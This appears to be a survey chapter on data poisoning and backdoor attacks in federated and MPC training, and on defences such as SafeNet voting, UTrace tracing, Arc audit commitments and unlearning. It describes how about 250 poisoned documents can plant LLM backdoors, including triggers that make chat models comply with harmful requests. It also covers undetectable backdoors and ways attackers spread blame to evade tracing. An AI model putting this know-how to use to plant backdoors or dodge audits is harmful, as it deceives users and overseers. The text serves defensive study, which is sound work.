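*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a drawback of bucketing. If all five malicious clients land in different pairs, they contaminate five of the 13 buckets, so the malicious share rises from 20% of clients to 38% of buckets. The random pairing may also fail to reduce the differences in some rounds, and attackers can do the most damage in those rounds.

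Centred clipping did best because it limits unusual updates instead of discarding them. However, someone has to choose how much an update can change the result. The experiments also measured only overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the method stops backdoors.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that their limit can be avoided if a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero as training approaches the best model, so an attacker's updates stand out. Many modern neural networks are large enough, but the proof also requires the honest clients to differ only mildly during training.

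The children's hospital's data breaks that condition. For the parameter that only its patients need, the clients' average squared distance from the mean gradient is nine times the squared mean gradient. With 10% malicious clients and geometric-median aggregation, the proof allows a ratio of at most about 0.01. A larger model therefore helps groups of broadly similar clients much more than it helps a single unusual one.

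### Knowing enough to judge an update

Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that robustness conflicts with learning, because anyone who could recognise every harmful update would have little to gain from other people's data. They consider two common kinds of test.

Some tests, including norm bounds, measure an update's distance from a reference and reject the update if that distance exceeds a limit. If a participant could choose a reference and a limit that accepted every good update and no bad one, they could search through the possible updates, keep those that passed and build a good model alone.

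Other tests measure how an update changes the model's accuracy, but a participant can run them only on the kinds of data it holds. It therefore cannot detect damage on the kinds of data it lacks, which are also the kinds it has most to learn about.

In an experiment where ten participants trained a model on handwritten digits, one participant used varying amounts of data to judge the others' updates. With 10% of the data, it accepted 32% or 37% of the harmful updates, depending on the test. All the participants were honest, and "harmful" meant only that an update made the model worse on the full dataset. Attackers who tailored their updates to the test could probably get more of them accepted.

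Raynal and Troncoso also varied the limit in a distance test with 20 participants, two of them malicious. At a limit of 0.5, honest participants learned nothing in 50 rounds. At a limit of 5, they learned quickly, but the attackers could overwrite the model almost completely.

Their most worrying example is a model that predicts diabetes, trained by ten participants, two of them malicious. The attack succeeded against all three distance tests they tried, including the norm bound from RoFL, and the final models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. Because most people in the test data did not have diabetes, the error rate was 32%. This matched the best result in the original study of this task, so the models would have passed a check of overall accuracy.

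In this attack, the malicious participants saw everyone else's updates before sending their own, which secure aggregation prevents. Raynal and Troncoso note that estimating those updates from earlier rounds works almost as well.

The general argument is less conclusive than the examples. Both theorems have only proof sketches, and the one about distance covers only perfect tests, not those that catch most attacks. The search for a good model could also take too long to be practical, so a participant might still benefit from collaborating.

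Judging a model also usually takes less data than training one. With 400 test examples, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points, while training may need many thousands of examples. Several participants can judge a model together. SLVR, described earlier, tests updates on hidden samples from a committee of clients, who together know more than any one client.

These objections apply mainly to common inputs. If an attack affects one input in 1,000, a random sample of 400 examples has only a 33% chance of containing one. If only one hospital treats children, no committee of other hospitals can tell whether its update improves the model for children.

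### Room for attack under any training method

*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018), later retitled *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, showed that no filter, however well designed, can completely remove the problem of poisoning. Its theorem covers any procedure that turns the parties' data into a model by a fixed rule, including one that filters the data first.

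Suppose that training ends badly with probability μ when everyone is honest. A bad ending could be a model whose error exceeds some limit, or one that misclassifies a particular patient. An attacker who controls k of the m parties can raise this probability to at least

$$\mu' \;\ge\; \mu^{\,1 - pk/m}$$

p limits how much the attacker can change what a corrupted party submits. If p is 1, there is no limit, and if p is 0.1, at least nine tenths of the party's data are honestly generated.

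For example, if training ends badly 5% of the time and the attacker fully controls five of 20 parties, the probability rises to at least 0.05^0.75, or 10.6%. If p is 0.1, that minimum is only 5.4%.

A game with two coins shows where the formula comes from. Two parties each toss a coin, and the outcome is bad if both report heads, which has a probability of a quarter. If an attacker controls one party and always reports heads, the probability rises to a half. The formula gives the same answer, because 0.25^0.5 is 0.5.

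The attacker chooses among examples that an honest party could have submitted, favouring those that more often lead to a bad model when it simulates the rest of the training. If the honest data contain no wrong labels, the attacker's data contain none either. Inspecting the records one at a time would reveal nothing wrong, since only the selection is biased.

The theorem also applies to false alarms that halt training, because the attacker can choose any outcome that the submitted data determine as the "bad" one. If a protocol halts 5% of honest runs by mistake, an attacker who controls a quarter of the parties could raise that rate to 10.6% using only plausible data.

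The guaranteed increase is often small. With one corrupt party out of 20, a 5% probability rises to 5.8%, and an outcome that never happens in honest training stays at zero. The theorem gives a minimum that applies to every method, and real attacks can do much more. Chaudhari and colleagues, for example, planted a backdoor every time with one client out of 20.

It also assumes that the attacker can draw samples resembling every party's data, and that the parties submit examples in turn, with the attacker seeing all earlier ones. Private training hides those examples, which can limit the attacker. For example, if the outcome is bad when the two coins differ, an attacker who sees the other coin first can always force a bad outcome. If each party must commit to its coin before seeing the other's, the probability of a bad outcome stays at a half. But hiding the coins doesn't help in the game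 where two heads are bad, because the attacker reports heads whatever the other party does.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can also hide a backdoor in the finished model that no efficient test will find.

One kind of backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer can modify any model so that it misbehaves only on inputs carrying a valid signature. A tester who can submit inputs but not look inside the model would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor.

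The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the model's architecture, weights and training data. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the backdoor stays hidden for particular algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, but not for neural networks in general.

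Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any practical computer. They also assume that the attacker does the training, which fits outsourced training better than it fits a client contributing data. In MPC training, the servers can generate the random numbers jointly, so no single server can choose them, and the tag checks described earlier can stop a server from altering the computation. In federated learning, the server averages a malicious client's update with many others, and these constructions do not account for that averaging.

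*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a preprint published this month, examines attackers who can only poison data. Such an attacker labels some inputs as triggers and hopes the model will learn the rule that distinguishes them. Kaneko argues that training on these examples is itself a way of learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, poisoned data cannot teach it to the model either.

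Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was easy to recover, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When recovering the key would require solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The two papers are compatible because Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker controls the randomness or the model itself, while Kaneko's controls only the labels. Kaneko's result therefore does not cover a federated client that submits a crafted update.

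The defender in Kaneko's argument also needs examples labelled as triggers, which are hard to get when the poisoned data are hidden and nobody has noticed the backdoor. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor, and the proof concerns only reconstruction. It shows that the trigger rule need not stay hidden for ever, but not that an ordinary check would find the backdoor in time.

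### A few hundred documents among millions

Even detectable poison is hard to find if there is very little of it. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controlled. On that view, larger datasets offer some protection, because the attacker must supply more documents to reach the same percentage.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned data matters. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the larger models trained on more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained 72 models in all to rule out chance and the effect of dataset size.

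The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the backdoor made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned chat models so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

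A check based on the share of bad data is nearly useless against such an attack. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 random documents would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. For the smallest model, the chance would be about 30%. A distribution test would not detect such a small change either.

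A training method that provably withstood a certain share of poison would fare better. If it tolerated 0.1%, it would withstand about 600 times as much poison as the largest model received.

The experiments covered only simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors from initial training would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

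The result is most relevant to MPC training, where the parties pool their data and a single client could supply all the poisoned documents, although models trained with MPC are usually much smaller. It does not apply directly to federated learning, where the server averages updates instead of mixing documents.

Suppose an app has a million users, and the server selects 500 of them in each of 1,000 rounds. A client with 250 poisoned documents has a 39% chance of taking part at all. If it does, it will probably contribute to just one round, where its update will be one of 500 and subject to any norm bound.

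In their experiments, Souly and colleagues spread the poisoned documents throughout training. When they packed more of them into each batch, the attack needed more documents in total. They suspect that a model must take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. A client that takes part in one round contributes to only one step of the shared model, and later rounds without it may weaken the effect.

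But an attacker in federated learning might also succeed with fewer than 250 documents. In a small group whose members all take part in every round, a malicious member can train on the same few documents each time, or submit crafted updates instead.

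## Limiting and tracing poison that no check caught

A protocol halts only if a check fails, so if poison passes every check, training finishes and people start using the model. Two methods for MPC training can still help then. SafeNet limits how much any client can influence the model's answers, even if no one detects the poison. Once someone notices a wrong answer, UTrace looks for the clients whose data caused it.

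### One model and one vote per client

In ordinary MPC training, the servers train a single model on everyone's data, so one client's poison can affect all of it. In SafeNet, Chaudhari and colleagues have each client train a separate model instead:

1. Each client sets aside part of its data for validation (10% in the experiments) and trains a model on the rest.
2. It secret-shares the model and the validation data among the servers.
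3. The servers pool the validation data and measure each model's accuracy on it, working on shares.
4. They give each model a hidden 1 if its accuracy is above an agreed threshold, and a hidden 0 otherwise.
5. To answer a query, the servers run every model on it. Each model votes for a class, and the servers multiply its vote by its hidden 1 or 0. The class with the most votes is the answer.

The filter removes only clearly bad models. A model with a backdoor usually passes because it does well on ordinary data. The main protection against such a model is that it has only one vote.

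Suppose 20 clients train models to tell 1s from 7s, and three of the clients are malicious. For one image, 14 models vote for 1 and six vote for 7. If three of the 14 votes switched to 7, the result would be 11 to 9, and the answer would stay the same. A fourth switch would produce a tie. In general, if the leading class has c₁ votes and the next has c₂, changing the votes of up to t clients cannot change the answer, where

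$$t = \left\lceil \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. A vote of 14 to 6 gives t = 3, so the three malicious clients could not have decided the result. A vote of 12 to 8 gives t = 1, so they could have.

This guarantee covers any kind of poison, including backdoors that no test can find. It also covers clients that submit a crafted model instead of training one. However, it shows only that a few clients could not have changed the answer, which may still be wrong.

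The formula also accounts only for votes, but malicious clients could mislabel their validation data to try to get honest models filtered out. Chaudhari and colleagues calculate how much validation data prevents this. With ten clients, two of them malicious, and an accuracy threshold of 30%, about ten examples per client are enough if each honest model is wrong on less than 37.5% of inputs.

The accuracy of the majority vote depends on the accuracy of the individual models. Suppose each honest model is wrong on 20% of images, independently of the others. With 20 honest clients, the vote is wrong or tied on 0.3% of images. If three of the 20 are malicious and always vote for the wrong class, this rises to 3.8%, and with seven it rises to 50%. The paper's theorem formally allows seven malicious clients in this case, but its guarantee is very weak so close to the limit. Real models also tend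 to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the true error rates would probably be higher.

### How SafeNet compares with ordinary MPC training

The table shows results with one malicious client and three semi-honest servers. The researchers trained a linear model on handwritten digits from 20 clients and a neural network on clothing images from ten. The training times assume that ordinary MPC training goes through the data ten times.

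| | Digits, ordinary | Digits, SafeNet | Clothing, ordinary | Clothing, SafeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.1% | 88.7% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Success of a backdoor | 100% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Success of a targeted attack on easy inputs | 83% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Success of a targeted attack on hard inputs | 90% | 10% | 100% | 32% |
| Time under MPC | 41 minutes | 10 seconds | 94 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

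In a simpler test with only 1s and 7s, the backdoor failed completely even when nine of the 20 clients were malicious. SafeNet did worst on hard inputs, where honest models disagree and a few votes can decide the result.

SafeNet is faster because clients train on their own unencrypted data, and the servers only test the finished models. With four servers, one of them malicious, the time under MPC for the clothing network fell from almost four hours to six minutes. These figures leave out the clients' training time.

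Answering queries is slower, because the servers have to run every model. For the clothing network, each answer took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5. Clients can avoid most of the slowdown by starting from the same public model and retraining only its last layer. The servers then run the shared part once, and an answer takes about 1.6 times as long as with a single model. But the vote offers no protection if someone has tampered with the public model.

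Separate models are also less accurate than one model trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10 photos, individual clients' models reached 54% accuracy on average, their vote reached 63%, and a single model trained on the combined data reached 65%. SafeNet could guarantee correct answers on only 52% of test photos against any one malicious client, and on 40% against any two.

The vote works only if honest models usually agree. Chaudhari and colleagues made the clients' data increasingly different and found that SafeNet kept working until the imbalance was extreme, with each client holding mostly a few classes. The models' average accuracy on the pooled validation data then fell to 17%, and the protection failed. The researchers recommend not using SafeNet in such cases. Because training is quick, clients can detect the problem early and switch to another method.

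SafeNet also has difficulty with rare honest data, as the median and other outlier filters do. If only the children's hospital's model is right about children, the other nine hospitals' models can outvote it.

SafeNet makes false alarms much less harmful than halting does. If the filter wrongly rejects an honest model, the group loses one vote instead of a training run, and malicious clients cannot block training by submitting bad data. But a corrupt server could falsify the count, so the servers need the tags or duplicate messages described earlier and have to stop if those checks fail. The limit of one vote per client is also useless if an attacker can join under many names.

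### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose a group of companies has trained a malware detector, and a user reports that it classified a malicious program as harmless. UTrace, by Rose and colleagues, can rank the companies by how much their data pushed the model towards that answer, without revealing the data.

The servers have to prepare for this during training. At up to 50 points, they save secret shares of the current model, the learning rate (which sets how large each training step is) and a compressed gradient for every training example.

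Uncompressed gradients would take up far too much space, so UTrace keeps only the part of each gradient from the last layer or two and reduces it to a few random sums. For each CIFAR-10 image, it stores 64 numbers at each of 50 points, or 3,200 in total, which is slightly more than the 3,072 numbers in the image itself.

When a user reports a wrong answer, the servers score the clients on shares:

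1. For each saved model, they calculate the gradient that would push it towards the wrong answer.
2. They compare this gradient with that of every training example, using the same cosine similarity as FLTrust. They multiply each similarity by the learning rate and add up the results over all the saved models.
3. They average each client's highest example scores, using the top 32 for CIFAR-10.
4. They rank the clients by this average and name any client above a threshold.

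In symbols, the score of a training example z is

$$s(z) = \sum_{t} \eta_t \, \cos\big(g_t(z),\, \hat{g}_t\big)$$

where ηₜ is the learning rate at point t, gₜ(z) is the example's gradient and ĝₜ is the gradient for the wrong answer.

Averaging only the highest scores keeps a client from hiding a few poisoned examples among many clean ones. Suppose 50 of a client's 5,000 examples are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest score 0. The average over all 5,000 is 0.009, but the average of the top 32 is 0.9.

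Every model also makes ordinary mistakes that are nobody's fault. Rose and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that such a mistake would lead to a false accusation only about 0.1% of the time.

They compared UTrace with Camel, an earlier method by Lycklama and others. Camel approximately removes each client's influence from the model in turn and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. The table shows the share of malicious clients that each method identified in tests on CIFAR-10 with ten clients.

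| Attack | UTrace, 1 malicious | UTrace, 4 malicious | Camel's method, 1 malicious | Camel's method, 4 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a visible trigger | 99.8% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mislabelled group of similar images | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| Backdoor planted with correctly labelled images | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |
| One target, attacked with correctly labelled images | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
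| Backdoor designed to mislead Camel | 99.8% | 90% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

In these tests, UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of honest clients. Camel's method wrongly flagged up to 2.5% in the tests with a visible trigger.

Both methods performed poorly when the poisoned images had correct labels and only slight changes, because such images look much like honest data. When the threshold is too strict, UTrace's ranking could still give investigators a lead, although it would be weak grounds for an accusation. In the attack on a single target, the top-ranked client was malicious in every test, even though UTrace flagged none of the four malicious clients.

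The servers spend most of their time preparing the gradients. For CIFAR-10 on a fast local network, this took 374 hours with a semi-honest protocol and 1,372 hours, or 57 days, with a maliciously secure one. Camel's preparation, which Rose and colleagues compare to a full training run, took about twice as long. The group has to do this work even if nobody reports an attack. Each trace took less than a minute with the semi-honest protocol and about three and a half minutes with the maliciously secure one, but up to six hours over a slow connection.

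Tracing has the advantage of starting from an example of what the attack does, whereas a check that halts training has to detect poison before anyone knows its purpose. But tracing cannot begin until someone notices the damage. If an attacker uses a backdoor only a few times, nobody may ever report it.

### How attackers can spread the blame

The most obvious test of whether a client is responsible is to retrain the model without its data and see whether the wrong answer disappears. This fails if two clients hold the same poison, because removing either one leaves the other's copy in the training data. The backdoor then survives, and both clients appear innocent. Rose and colleagues prove this for an idealised case where the model is flexible enough to fit the clean and the poisoned data perfectly.

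UTrace is less vulnerable because an example's score doesn't depend on how many copies other clients hold, but it still identified fewer malicious clients when the poison was spread among four of them. One likely reason is that it flags clients whose scores stand out from the rest. If one client in ten has a high score and the others have equally low ones, the high score is three standard deviations above the average, but if four clients have that high score, each is only 1.2 standard deviations above.

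UTrace also assumes that poisoned examples push the model in roughly the same direction as the wrong answer they are meant to cause. This was true of the attacks tested. Rose and colleagues think an attack might avoid this by working indirectly through the model's earlier layers, but they have not shown that such an attack exists. UTrace might also miss an attack that the model learns between two saved points.

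A malicious user could also frame an honest client by reporting a wrong answer the model never gave. UTrace assumes that users report honestly and suggests adding cryptographic commitments to protect against those who don't.

### Tying an audit to the original training data

Commitments are even more important if an audit needs the clients' data again. Without them, a client that trained on poisoned records could pass the audit by submitting clean ones.

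Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, present a framework called Arc that prevents this:

1. Before training, each client commits to its dataset. The servers check that the commitment matches the data the client has secret-shared.
2. After training, the servers commit to the finished model and to the random numbers they used. They and the clients sign the full set of commitments.
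3. When a user receives an answer from the model, the servers add commitments to the user's input and the answer. The user keeps these commitments and signatures as a receipt.
4. If the user later requests an audit, the clients and the model's operator submit their data and model again. The servers check them against the commitments on the receipt before they trace the answer.

If a client submits different data, the check fails and identifies that client. A user also cannot request an audit of an invented answer, because it would have no valid receipt.

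Arc requires only security with abort during training but identifiable abort during the audit, so that a guilty client cannot keep stopping the audit anonymously.

With the receipts, the training servers also don't have to keep running or store secret shares for years. Lycklama and colleagues report that Arc's method of checking data against commitments is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they tested, and that its commitments are up to a million times smaller.

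However, clients have to keep their data for as long as an audit is possible, and privacy laws may require them to delete it. UTrace avoids this by storing compressed gradients instead. To combine the two methods, the commitments would have to cover those gradients as well, since anyone who could change the gradients could also change who is blamed.

### Removing a client's influence

Once an audit has identified a client, the group has to repair the model. This is easiest in SafeNet, where the servers can change the hidden 1 for that client's model to 0. The client immediately loses its vote, and no model has to be retrained.

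A single model trained on everyone's data has no separate part to switch off. The servers can retrain it without the client, but this takes about as long as the first run and loses any honest data the client contributed. Retraining works only if no other poison remains. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that it failed even when the defenders had identified 80% of the manipulated data. Manipulated data made up 1% of the training set, and the 0.2% that the defenders missed was enough to restore the harmful effect.

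This is a serious problem when the poison comes from several clients. In the test with mislabelled groups of images, UTrace identified only 24% of the malicious clients when there were four, so at least one would usually have remained and a second training run would have produced another poisoned model.

The alternative is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains that the result should ideally be equivalent to a model retrained without that data. Most practical methods only approximate this, and the evidence that they work against poison is mixed.

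Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that existing unlearning methods show some promise but currently offer little benefit over retraining. They also warn that narrow tests can create false confidence. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the defenders knew exactly which data was poisoned, and still found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when removing 5,000.

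*Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports a more encouraging result for Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters that matter most for the known poison. In experiments, this method removed a simple backdoor when the defenders had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. It can do better than retraining here because the model learns the same trigger from all the poisoned examples, so weakening its response to the known ones also weakens its response to the others.

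*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. This approach may be less useful when the poisoned examples have no common trigger, as with mislabelled data of many kinds.

*Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that users can also contribute data designed to slow down unlearning, then ask for its deletion. The attack works against methods whose running time depends on the data being removed. In private training, where even ordinary computation is slow, a client could use it to make removing its data take almost as long as retraining.
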